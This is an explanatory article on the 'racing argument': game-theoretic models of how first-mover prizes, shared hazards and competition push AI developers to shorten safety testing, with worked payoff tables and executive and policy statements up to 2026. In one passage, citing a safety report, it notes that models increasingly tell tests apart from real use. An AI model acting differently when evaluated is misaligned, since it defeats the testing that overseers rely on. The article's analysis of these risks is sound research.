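# Competitive racing and winner-take-all expectations as pressure to deploy unverified AI

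## What the racing argument claims and the terms it uses

According to the racing argument, developers of artificial intelligence (AI) who expect a large reward for being first, or a large loss from being second, have an incentive to shorten testing and deploy systems before anyone has shown that those systems are safe enough. They have this incentive even if all of them would rather take longer. The pressure can arise without anyone being careless or greedy, so better motives alone would not remove it.

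Economists were modelling races for patents by the late 1970s. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) applied the idea to AI. In its model, several teams compete to build the first AI, a team can pull ahead by skimping on precautions, and the winner's precautions determine the chance of a disaster. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) extended the argument to ordinary companies with customers, regulators and lawyers, and concluded that competition could push them to invest less in safety than they would like. By the autumn of 2026, the heads of leading AI companies were saying much the same about their own industry.

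### Four premises

The argument rests on four premises:

1. The reward depends on arriving before others.
2. Safety work costs time.
3. A disaster harms everyone, not only the developer who causes it.
4. No competitor can bind the others to wait.

The conclusion is that each developer does less safety work than all of them would choose together.

A race here means a competition in which the reward depends on finishing before others as well as on what the competitors build. Two bakeries on one street compete, but neither gains much by finishing its bread ten minutes sooner. A first-mover advantage is a gain that comes from arriving first. Askell and colleagues list the usual sources: patents and secrets that keep a product ahead, users who find it hard to switch, and early access to scarce chips, data and researchers. In a winner-take-all contest, the first to finish gets nearly the whole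 prize and the others get almost nothing. The racing argument doesn't require a contest that extreme. Askell and colleagues describe a "winner takes more" race, in which first place is worth more than second and second more than third. Evidence that AI is not winner-take-all therefore weakens the pressure to race but does not by itself count against the argument.

A developer's safety margin is the time, money and capability it gives up to lower the chance of a disaster. Testing takes time and money, a speed limit on a self-driving car reduces its capability, and a company that refuses to build a certain kind of facial recognition system loses revenue. Some safety work also speeds up development, but the premise about time still holds if that work does so less than other uses of the same staff and money would.

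Unverified AI is an AI system that its developer deploys before anyone has shown, by testing or argument, that it is safe enough. Such a system may turn out to be harmless. The term also covers systems released with precautions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several companies released models with added safeguards in 2025 after their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop weapons. The report also states that reliable testing before release has become harder, and that models now more often distinguish a test from real use. If a month of testing provides less assurance than it used to, a developer needs more months to show the same thing, and loses ground in a race with each extra month.

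### Two labs and one month of testing

Suppose two labs finish comparable systems on the same day. Each can release immediately or spend another month testing. In invented units, the lab that releases first earns 100 and the other earns 20. If both release on the same day, each has an even chance of coming first, so its expected earnings are 60. Each untested system adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a disaster, while a tested system adds none. A disaster would wipe out both labs' earnings and cost outsiders 1,000, which neither lab has to pay.

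If its rival tests, a lab expects 60 from testing too and 95 (100 × 0.95) from releasing at once, which guarantees it first place. If its rival releases at once, a lab expects 19 (20 × 0.95) from testing, because it comes second, and 54 (60 × 0.90) from releasing. Releasing has the higher expected value in both cases, so both labs release and each expects 54, although each would expect 60 if both tested. Outsiders face an expected loss of 100 that the extra month would have prevented.

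The two decisions to release form a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Real developers can reach one without calculating anything. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that each team might gradually reduce its safety in response to the others doing the same.

The table gives what one lab expects to earn with all four premises in place, and then with each of them removed in turn.

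| | Rival tests, lab tests | Rival tests, lab releases | Rival releases, lab tests | Rival releases, lab releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four premises hold | 60 | 95 | 19 | 54 |
| Order of arrival does not affect the reward | 60 | 57 | 57 | 54 |
| Testing takes no time | 60 | 57 | 57 | 54 |
| Each lab pays for the harm its system does to outsiders | 60 | 45 | 19 | 4 |
| A rule binds both labs to the same choice | 60 | not possible | not possible | 54 |

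The labs test in every row except the top one. If the order of release does not matter, or if testing is instant, releasing early adds danger and brings no benefit. Under a binding rule, the only remaining comparison is between 60 and 54.

The prize makes both labs hurry. They would still have hurried if a disaster had threatened only the lab that caused it, since a 5 percent chance of losing everything is worth accepting for certain first place. The shared harm explains why a lab's self-interest does little to restrain it, and why people outside the two labs should care. It is also hard to repair in the way the table shows, because a lab that stands to earn 100 cannot pay a bill for 1,000. Askell and colleagues warn that a company that can lose no more than it can pay may give too little weight to the worst outcomes.

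With these same prizes, a lab does better to wait, whatever its rival does, once each untested system carries more than a 40 percent chance of disaster. The four premises therefore create pressure to deploy untested systems, but whether that pressure prevails depends on how large the prize is relative to the danger the developers themselves face. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds something similar in a much fuller model, where two firms adjust their speed continuously and a disaster ends the profits of both. The firms race when the risk is low and hold back when it is high, even without a government making them. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can last.

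### Doubts about the premises

The advantage of being first may be small, because late entrants can learn from the pioneer's research, see what the market wants and wait until regulations are clear. Askell and colleagues cite work that finds the advantages of entering late often outweigh those of going first, and they present their own analysis as one of "more pessimistic scenarios". They also doubt that the AI race has an end. Companies may be competing to stay ahead indefinitely, in which case the pressure to trade safety for speed is strongest when competitors are close and weaker for a company with a long lead.

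There is also a good objection to the premise about time. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that spending on safety is hard to separate from spending on a better product, and that fierce competition should increase safety spending for many types of accident. For example, an AI agent that deletes its users' files will lose users. But the paper also argues that the leading AI companies neglect research into rare catastrophes. Both claims can be true, because customers pay for safety they notice, and they can't see whether a company is preventing a catastrophe that has not happened yet.

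Drug makers also benefit from reaching the market early, but they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market forces have made established industries bear more of the consequences of their own failures. They think these forces are weaker in AI, where buyers cannot easily judge how safe a system is, regulators lack information, and much of the harm may fall on people who did not buy the system. If they are right, different rules could make racing much less dangerous.

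Competitors who want to bind one another to wait run into competition law, which exists partly to stop companies from colluding. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. A common rule, meaning a limit that binds every competitor at once, differs from a pledge. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed in September 2026, commits them to safety controls and audits. But it has no penalties and no limit on speed, as the economist Gan (2026) observes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. It therefore does not refute the fourth premise as it applies to waiting.

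### Companies and states

People speak of "the AI race" as if there were one. There are at least two, and the premises fit them differently.

Companies compete for customers, investors and staff under a government that can, at least in principle, impose a common rule and make them pay for harm. States compete for security and power with no such authority above them. A company that comes second can often still sell something, whereas government officials may fear that a rival state with a lead could turn it into lasting dominance. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the possibility that such officials would tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they found falling behind unacceptable.

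A result about companies does not automatically apply to states. Fudenberg and Koh interpret their players as profit-maximising firms and say only that the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. A government has citizens to protect from a disaster, which should make it more careful than a firm that counts only its own profits, but it also has reasons to fear defeat that no firm has. The four premises are not enough to determine which of these matters more.

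The race between states also affects the race between companies, because it gives a government a reason not to restrain its own developers. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying in September 2026, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." On that reasoning, the US government, the only body able to bind American companies, declines to do so. Even a government willing to restrain AI companies faces a narrower problem, because they can move to a country with looser rules.

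In both races, labs act on the advantage they expect from finishing first. A lab decides whether to spend an extra month on testing before anyone knows how large that advantage is, and it may be much smaller than expected. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) notes that winner-take-all assumptions may prove mistaken if several developers reach advanced AI within a short time of each other, or if espionage and independent discovery make it impossible to monopolise. Developers who believed in the larger prize would still have cut their testing.

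Beliefs about rivals work the same way. In the two-lab example, a lab that wrongly thinks its competitor is about to release has as much reason to hurry as one that is right. Better information would relieve some of the pressure to race if the prize is an illusion, but only a change in the incentives will do so if the prize is real.

### Who is competing, and what they say about it

As of December 2026, the leading developers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Chinese developers trail them with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported in July that these models were catching up, and that American companies and policymakers feared losing the lead to China if they slowed down alone. The article also described a petition in which more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies cited "intense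 competitive pressure" as the reason no single company could slow down.

Their employers now describe competition this way too. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a race to the bottom driven by commercial competition "very real". OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes. Their reason, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, is that cautious companies would fall behind without shared rules. OpenAI had paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, which it said came "at a real competitive cost".

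These statements are good evidence that executives see rivalry as an obstacle, or at least want to appear to. They are weaker evidence that rivalry, rather than the companies' own ambition, determines how fast they move. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that a commercial race makes the risks worse but points out that Amodei's company is currently winning it. A leading company could benefit from a rule that keeps companies in their current positions, and other critics have warned that government intervention could mainly protect incumbents.

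The executives also do not reject competition itself. *People must remain in control of the future*, the OpenAI statement containing Altman and Brockman's proposal, credits competition with driving progress, giving people choice and helping to prevent a concentration of power. Amodei argues that companies can also improve each other's practices, because a practice that attracts recruits to one company soon interests the others. He opposes stopping AI development entirely, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. He would therefore slow the race between companies while still trying to win the race between states, and it is not obvious that anyone can do both.

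The credibility of the racing argument depends on whether its conclusion still follows when there are more than two developers, when they can hide their progress, and when they move many times instead of once. It also depends on whether the prize for arriving first is as large as the competitors expect, what they believe about falling behind, and whether that belief changes what they do. Finally, it depends on how developers and states have behaved when caution threatened their position in the race.

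## How a prize for finishing first lowers safety

The two labs in the earlier example could only release immediately or test for a month. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong and colleagues let teams choose their level of caution on a continuous scale and calculate how careful each team will be. They published the model in 2013 as a report of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute and in 2016 in the journal *AI & Society*. Several later models extend it.

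### The rules of the race

A number of teams, n, compete to build the first AI. Each has a capability, c, which is how fast it could go with no precautions. Each team's capability is random, with every value between 0 and μ (mu) equally likely. Each team then chooses its level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (no danger). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions don't affect the outcome.

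A team that drops every precaution adds one point to its score, and μ determines how much that point helps. One point is half the distance between the weakest and strongest possible teams when μ is 2, and a tenth when μ is 10.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. In the two-lab example, first place was worth 100, second place 20 and a disaster 0, so the enmity was 0.8.

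Enmity is the loss a team suffers if a rival succeeds, divided by the loss it suffers in a disaster, with both losses measured from its own success. Defined this way, it doesn't require hostility. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, distinguish two sources of enmity. States may already be bitter rivals. The United States would presumably have accepted less risk in building the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain rather than Germany. Or the technology may be so powerful that losing is dangerous whoever wins, whereas even bitter rivals would take few risks over a slightly better fighter jet.

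The severity of a disaster also affects a team's enmity. Suppose winning is worth 100 to a team, a rival's success 20 and a disaster −300. Compared with winning, the team would be 80 worse off if a rival succeeded and 400 worse off in a disaster, so its enmity is 80/400, or 0.2.

### When no team knows how capable it is

Armstrong and colleagues first consider the case where no team knows any team's capability, including its own. They thought AI research in 2013 was close to this case, because researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. Since nothing distinguishes the n teams, they all choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n.

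Now let one team cut its safety by a tiny amount, ε.

1. Its score rises by ε, so it wins the races it would otherwise have lost by less than ε. Wherever the best rival's capability lies, the team's own capability falls in the narrow band just below it with probability ε/μ. The team's chance of winning therefore rises by ε/μ.
2. Winning is worth s to the team and losing is worth (1 − e)s, so each race it turns from a loss into a win gains it es. The expected gain from the cut is ε × es/μ.
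3. The cut also makes the team's AI more dangerous, which matters only if the team would have won anyway. That happens with probability 1/n, so the expected cost is ε/n.

The team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

es/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(en).

If μ is at least en, even a team at full safety would lose at least as much as it gained from a first cut in precautions, so every team takes full precautions. Otherwise the chance of a disaster is 1 − μ/(en).

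The number of teams affects only the risk a team takes by cutting safety. A team with four rivals gains as much from a small cut in safety as a team with one rival does, but it is less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness.

The formula also shows that racing usually reduces safety without eliminating it. A reading-group note on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, *superintelligence 28 collaboration*, explains that a team that spends nothing on safety is trying to win a world that will be worth nothing, so it would often prefer a smaller chance of winning something better. In the formula, precautions disappear only as μ approaches 0, when skill hardly matters and the outcome depends almost entirely on recklessness.

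### When teams learn their own position, or everyone's

Suppose next that each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rivals'. Armstrong and colleagues call this private information. A team with capability x has a probability of (x/μ)ⁿ⁻¹ of being the most capable, so a weak team risks little by gambling, because it will probably lose anyway. Balancing gain against cost as before gives

s(x) = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1.

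Strong teams are careful, unlike weak ones. A stronger team's extra precautions never use up its whole advantage, so the most capable team still wins. The winner can therefore be careless only if every team is weak.

With public information, all the teams know one another's capabilities. Call the gap between the best team and the second best Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ. It would then expect about s − Δ from winning, compared with (1 − e)s from losing. The leader is secure once these are equal, which gives

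s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1.

The leader always wins, but a leader with a small advantage can afford very little safety.

The chance of a disaster follows by averaging over all the capabilities the teams might have. With private information it is

"Racing to the Precipice" models a race in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses how much safety precaution to take, and more precaution slows it down. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and μ, and teams know only their own. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds a rival winning safely, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster). In equilibrium, the probability that the winning AI causes a disaster is 1 − nμ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) if μ is below en − e + 1, and (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ) otherwise. With two teams and μ = 1, raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 increases that probability from about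 56% to 67%, because teams that care more about finishing first take fewer precautions.

With public information it is

The probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) if μ is below e. Otherwise it is higher by (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ), because a leader whose advantage exceeds e cannot be more than fully safe.

If enmity is 1 and μ is 2, two teams with no information each choose a safety level s of 2/(1 × 2) = 1, so there is no danger. With private information, each team chooses a safety level of x/2, where x is its capability. The winner's capability averages 4/3, so its safety averages 2/3 and the risk is 1/3. With public information, the risk is 1 − 2/3 + 1/12, or 5/12. With five teams, the risk is 3/5 with no information, 2/3 with private information and just over 2/3 with public information.

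The table adds results for a lower enmity and a higher μ.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Importance of capability (μ) | Risk, no information | Risk, private information | Risk, public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 0% | 1.3% | 10% |
| 5 | 1 | 10 | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |

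These figures illustrate the mechanism and do not estimate the danger from any real race. Some are also sensitive to the choice of parameters. The 0% in the top row is exactly on the boundary where full safety stops being an equilibrium, and reducing μ from 2 to 1.5 raises that figure to 25%.

### Four influences on the danger

The first two results are intuitive. Danger falls as capability becomes more important relative to risk-taking, because cutting corners then gains a team less. Armstrong and colleagues think the technology largely determines this, though funders could favour research in which recklessness brings little advantage. Danger also falls as enmity between teams falls, and people can influence enmity more directly. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing it by building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova,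 Müller and Harack, 2021) extends the model with a pledge to give away part of the winner's profits, which works by lowering enmity.

More teams usually mean more danger, including in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a later model in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. With private information, however, extra teams can reduce the risk. At a μ of 10, going from two teams to five lowers it from 1.3% to 0.5%, because only weak teams take risks in that case, and five teams are less likely than two to all be weak.

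Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that giving teams no information is never more dangerous than either alternative, and is usually safer. Their formulas show that even the strongest possible team is no more careful after learning its position than it would have been without that knowledge, so strong teams do not offset the recklessness of teams that learn they are weak. All the weaker teams are either less careful or, where there is plenty of room for safety, equally careful.

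Whether public information is worse than private depends on the race. As μ grows, the chance of a close race falls in proportion to 1/μ, while the chance that all n teams are weak falls in proportion to 1/μⁿ, so at large μ a close race is much more likely. That is why, with two teams and a μ of 10, the risk is 10% with public information and only 1.3% with private.

Private information can be riskier than public information when both μ and enmity are low. With two teams and both values at 0.5, the risk is 67% with public information and 78% with private. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest more openness in races of that kind and more secrecy in the others, though they concede that secrecy makes it harder to build trust. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms respond to each other over time, hidden capabilities make mutual restraint harder.

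### The highest score always wins

In the 2013 model, a team with even the slightest lead is certain to win. The essay *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* identifies this sharp threshold as the source of much of the pressure to cut safety in models of this kind. When two teams are level, either can win by cutting safety slightly. Because such a small cut adds almost no risk and wins the race, each team keeps undercutting the other.

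The essay replaces the cliff with odds that change smoothly, and derives a more general condition. A developer gains by moving effort from safety to speed only if

The percentage fall in a developer's chance of building a safe AI, divided by the percentage rise in its chance of winning, is less than the share of its expected prize that it would lose if the rival won.

Suppose a developer shifts effort from safety to speed, reducing its chance of building a safe AI by 10% and raising its chance of winning by 5%. The ratio of the safety loss to the gain in winning is 2. To decide whether the shift is worthwhile, the developer can compare this ratio with the share of its expected value from winning that it would lose if a rival won instead. That share cannot exceed 1, so the shift is a mistake. If the chance of winning rises by 20%, the ratio is 0.5, and the shift is worthwhile if the share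 is more than half. When both sides are equally safe, the share equals the enmity. When the rival is much more careful, the share can be negative, in which case the developer does best to slow down and let the rival win.

A commenter on the essay argues that more information probably does little harm if falling just behind the leader doesn't sharply reduce a developer's expected payoff. Real developers are uncertain who will win, and those who come second can still capture a lot of value.

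Emery-Xu and colleagues tested much the same idea in a formal model where luck partly determines the winner, and varied how decisive a small lead is. More decisive races were usually more dangerous. Public information was worse than private only when the race was highly decisive, so the warning against publishing capabilities applies only to such races. In their example, with an enmity of 0.9 and a μ of 1.44, public information became worse at a decisiveness of 6, where a team whose score is 0.1 ahead wins about 65% of the time. Teams that knew nothing, even about themselves, were always at least as safe as teams that knew only their own capability, however decisive the race was.

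They also suggest that a race becomes more decisive as its goal gets closer. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942, the American and British governments knew much better what extra effort would achieve. On this account, the pressure to neglect safety grows just as the technology becomes capable of causing the disaster.

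Two historical cases fit the prediction that public knowledge of a small gap makes rivals hurry. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik publicly in 1957, and the United States, which was close behind, sped up its own satellite programme. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret and did not set off a race. These cases are weaker evidence about safety, because a government can speed up by spending more instead of taking fewer precautions.

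### One choice and one finish line

Each team in the 2013 model chooses its level of safety once. Real teams could reach the same level through a series of small cuts, but teams that move many times can also wait, watch and retaliate, which the model does not include. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race over many rounds, and developers can follow or skip safety procedures in each one.

The model's assumption that the race has a finish line is harder to defend. Another commenter on the 2018 essay proposes modeling hundreds of rounds in which developers receive money and power in proportion to their investment in capability. A company that produces nothing profitable this year can't afford a large research team next year. Racing could be just as intense under those conditions, but the prospect of a single victory would not be the cause. A Lawfare article objects that competitors rapidly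 copy AI advances, so a lead may not last long enough to be worth much. The model can represent a small prize for first place as low enmity, but it can't represent a competition that never ends.

A single finish line also supports the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that a loser might still build its own system. The main version of the model in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) gives every developer an independent chance of causing a disaster, whoever wins.

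The risk depends heavily on whether the losing team can also cause harm. In the 2013 model, with public information and an enmity of 1, the runner-up drops all its precautions, which does no harm because it always loses. If its tests were dangerous too, the model would underestimate the risk. When Emery-Xu and colleagues made the danger depend on the loser's safety as well, it rose regardless of what the teams knew. Each team took fewer precautions because part of the benefit went to its rival.

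### Safety that only slows a team down

In the model, each unit of safety lowers a team's speed by one point. If it lowered speed by only half a point, the results would be the same as if μ had doubled. For five teams with no information, an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, this would reduce the risk from 60% to 20%. If safety did not reduce speed, every team would choose full safety, regardless of enmity or the number of teams.

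All four findings therefore hold only if further precautions slow a team down. The model also suggests that research which reduces this delay could do as much good as research which makes AI development depend more on skill. A team that could achieve the same safety with less delay would have less reason to skip precautions.

### A disaster that destroys everything

In the model, a disaster leaves every team with a payoff of 0. Bova and colleagues note that this covers even disasters from which society would recover, provided that they wipe out the prize for all the teams equally. A disaster that led governments to ban the technology might do this.

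The original model by Armstrong and colleagues already allows a catastrophe to be worse than winning is good, although Roussel and colleagues think it understates the catastrophe and present allowing for this as a departure. Setting a disaster at 0 only fixes the scale. If winning is worth 1, losing safely 0 and a disaster −C, the enmity is 1/(1 + C). A disaster four times as bad as winning is good therefore gives an enmity of 0.2. For five teams with public information and a μ of 2, that reduces the risk from 67% to 22%.

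Roussel and colleagues change the choice available, letting two states either pause or race. A state that wins by racing runs a 15% risk of catastrophe. At the lower level of technological uncertainty they consider, their formulas imply that evenly matched states competing for the whole prize will pause even if their rival races once C reaches about 9, which corresponds to an enmity of about 0.1. An enmity of 1 thus describes a team that fears defeat as much as catastrophe, and anyone who uses the model to predict a desperate race has to explain why developers would see the two as equal.

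Armstrong and colleagues assume that a disaster hurts everyone equally. In the main version of *To regulate or not*, the risk falls on the developer who ignores safety, so a disaster doesn't harm rivals.

### Equal enmity

Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity towards every other, and mention unequal enmity as a possible refinement. With public information, this refinement matters a great deal. The leader's safety is Δ/e because the runner-up stops trying to overtake at that level, so e is the runner-up's enmity, not the leader's.

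If the leader is ahead by 0.3 and the runner-up's enmity is 0.9, the highest safety level the leader can choose without risking defeat is 0.33, even if its own enmity is zero. If the runner-up's enmity is 0.4, that level rises to 0.75. A leader that wants to be careful can therefore raise its safety level more by making defeat bearable for the runner-up than by caring less about winning.

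## Shared harm and the number of competitors

A developer that would lose everything in a disaster has a reason to be careful, but less reason than a group of developers acting together. Suppose three labs are building equally dangerous systems and one of them waits a month. All three become a little safer, but the lab that waited gets only a third of that benefit and is the only one to lose a month of progress. The rest of the danger it could have prevented falls on others and so does not restrain it, an effect called the hazard externality.

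The lab that waited also falls behind. Its chance of winning drops, and its rivals' chances rise by the same total amount, an effect economists call business stealing. The three labs together lose nothing from this shift, because one of them will win the prize anyway, but each lab will still give something up to get a head start.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a broader form of the externality, in which companies have weaker reasons to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace back to them. By contrast, in Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a catastrophe at any lab wipes out all of them, including the one responsible, yet they still race. The paper combines the hazard externality and the contest for the prize in one condition and calculates how much speed each adds.

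### Computing power and safety knowledge

Gan's model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power among serving customers, safety research and capability research, which produces stronger models. Gan fixes the safety share at 5%, so each lab chooses only its capability share, which stays constant throughout the period.

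Using a powerful model adds some danger every month, and training a stronger one with unknown properties adds more. Safety knowledge reduces both dangers. In Gan's baseline, a year of safety research multiplies the danger at every later stage by about 0.36. A slower lab therefore knows more when it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends longer exposed to the risks of that level. If the labs learned nothing from safety research, delay would only add exposure, and even a common rule would not slow them down. Waiting helps less to the extent that safety lessons from today's models fail to carry over to stronger ones.

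Gan calls the net benefit of one more month of delay the value of a month, V. It is how much that month lowers the cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly risks of catastrophe over the takeoff period. If V is 8% a month and the chance of getting through safely is 25%, a month's delay raises that chance to about 27%.

### When a lab will wait another month

Suppose N identical labs compete for a prize. Each lab discounts the future, so every month of delay reduces its expected payoff by a fraction r. The prize is a fraction π (pi) of the industry's total final value, and the labs receive the rest whoever wins. Each month ahead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ, where κ (kappa) measures how much a head start helps.

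If one lab waits a month while the others carry on:

1. Its own system becomes safer. That system accounts for one Nth of the industry's danger, so the hazard falls by V/N.
2. The lab loses r by arriving later.
3. Its chance of winning, which was 1/N, falls by κ(N − 1)/N². As a fraction of its expected payoff, this costs κ(N − 1)π/N.

The lab accepts the delay if V/N is at least r + κ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying through by N gives

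V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Under a common rule, every lab waits. The hazard falls by the full V, each lab loses r, and nobody's odds change. The condition is then

V ≥ r.

In Gan's baseline, there are three labs, r is 0.25% a month, κ is 0.075 and π is one half. Under a common rule, labs accept another month of delay if it lowers the hazard by at least 0.25%. A racing lab accepts it only if the hazard falls by at least 8.3%, which is 33 times as much. Discounting accounts for 0.25 percentage points of that 8.3%, the hazard externality for 0.5 and the contest for 7.5.

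This contest is far from winner-take-all. A lab a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other wins the prize 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three are level. The multiple of 33 is partly due to the low discount rate of 3% a year. If investors wanted 12% a year, r would be about 1% a month, and in the same contest a racing lab would require roughly ten times as much as a common rule would.

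### The calibrated race

| Gan's scenario | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, head start does not affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three labs, common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
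| Three labs, common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Even a research share of 0.06% after 69 months gives a lab more computing power for research than its entire original stock, because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and so grows about 2,900-fold over that period. The 95% research share for four or five labs is the most that the fixed safety share allows, and it leaves no computing power for customers. Unlike real labs, Gan's labs do not need revenue to pay for research, so the model probably overstates how much computing power labs in a crowded industry would devote to it.

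These results come from a scenario, not from measurements. The three companies, the 18 months and the 75% are from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumes that racing labs put half their computing power into capability research, and chooses the value of κ that produces that share. The contest's effect is therefore the part of this assumed behavior that discounting and the hazard externality don't explain. If real labs hurry because their founders are ambitious, or because they think the danger is small, this method attributes their haste to the prize too.

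The calculation supports the claim that if labs faced a danger this large and understood it, discounting and the hazard externality would justify skipping a month of delay only when that month was worth less than 0.75%. In that case, those two factors could not explain why labs skip months worth 8.3%.

Gan's benchmark is the common rule that maximises the labs' joint payoff, which excludes effects on everyone else. Counting outsiders' lives would favour more caution, but counting customers' benefits from getting better AI sooner could favour less.

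### How much of the danger comes from the contest

A common rule lowers the probability of catastrophe by 69 percentage points, from 75% to 6%. Removing only the contest lowers it to 12%, which is 91% of that reduction. This does not necessarily mean that the prize accounts for nearly all of the added risk.

The conclusion doesn't hold if the two forces are removed in the opposite order. If each lab first has to count all the danger its own research adds, while still competing for the prize, the probability falls from 75% to 33%. Removing the contest after that closes only 39% of the original gap. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that gets a third of the benefit of waiting needs that benefit to be three times as large before it will give anything up, including its head start. Removing either force therefore removes most of the danger they create together.

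| Risk at full speed | Share of gap closed if the contest goes first | Share if it goes second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 91% | 39% | 65% |
| 25% | 69% | 20% | 44% |

At the lower level of risk, the hazard externality explains the larger part on average. Below a risk of about 12%, the labs race even without a prize, because discounting and the hazard externality alone push them past the 50% share. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers that give median risks of 5 to 10%, but argues that the risk in a full-speed takeoff should be higher. Executives who believe the lower figures will act on them even if the figures are wrong, and shrinking the prize would then slow them less than holding them accountable for the harm.

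Labs' responses can offset part of the benefit of better safety research. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would lower the risk from 75% to 63% if the labs kept the same speed. But they raise their research share from 50% to 61%, so the risk falls only to 66%.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the bleaker result that the size of the catastrophe does not deter anyone from deploying. The risk appears in every player's payoff and cancels out of the condition that determines when they deploy. That makes sense if a player faces the same danger whether it or its rival deploys first. In Gan's model the risk doesn't cancel, because a lab that waits makes itself somewhat safer, so a greater danger gives it more reason to wait.

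### Dividing the same resources among more firms

Each lab that Gan adds to the industry brings its own computing power. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by the political economists Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, instead assumes a fixed pool of resources for the whole industry, so each firm's share shrinks as the number of firms grows. Each firm divides its share between speed and safety.

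*Existential Risk and the AGI Race* (Dziuda and Bueno de Mesquita, 2026) summarizes a seminar on the model. In the model, luck partly determines when each firm finishes the race, and the chance of catastrophe depends on how much the winner spent on speed relative to safety. A catastrophe severely harms every firm. If there is no catastrophe, the winner takes the prize.

An extra rival gives a firm less reason to hurry, because the firm's own speed is less likely to decide the race. But it also gives the firm less reason to be careful, because the firm suffers from its own recklessness only if it wins, and it is less likely to win.

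A simplified version shows how the balance can tip towards speed. Suppose a firm's chance of winning equals its share of the industry's total speed. If one of two firms goes 1% faster, its chance rises from 50% to about 50.25%, a relative gain of 0.5%. If one of ten firms does the same, its chance rises from 10% to about 10.09%, a relative gain of 0.9%. The firm also weights the danger it adds by its chance of winning, so its decision depends on the relative gain, which is nearly twice as large with ten firms.

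In the full model, fragmentation therefore shifts resources from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe. Firms in the model move faster than is best for society, no matter how many there are.

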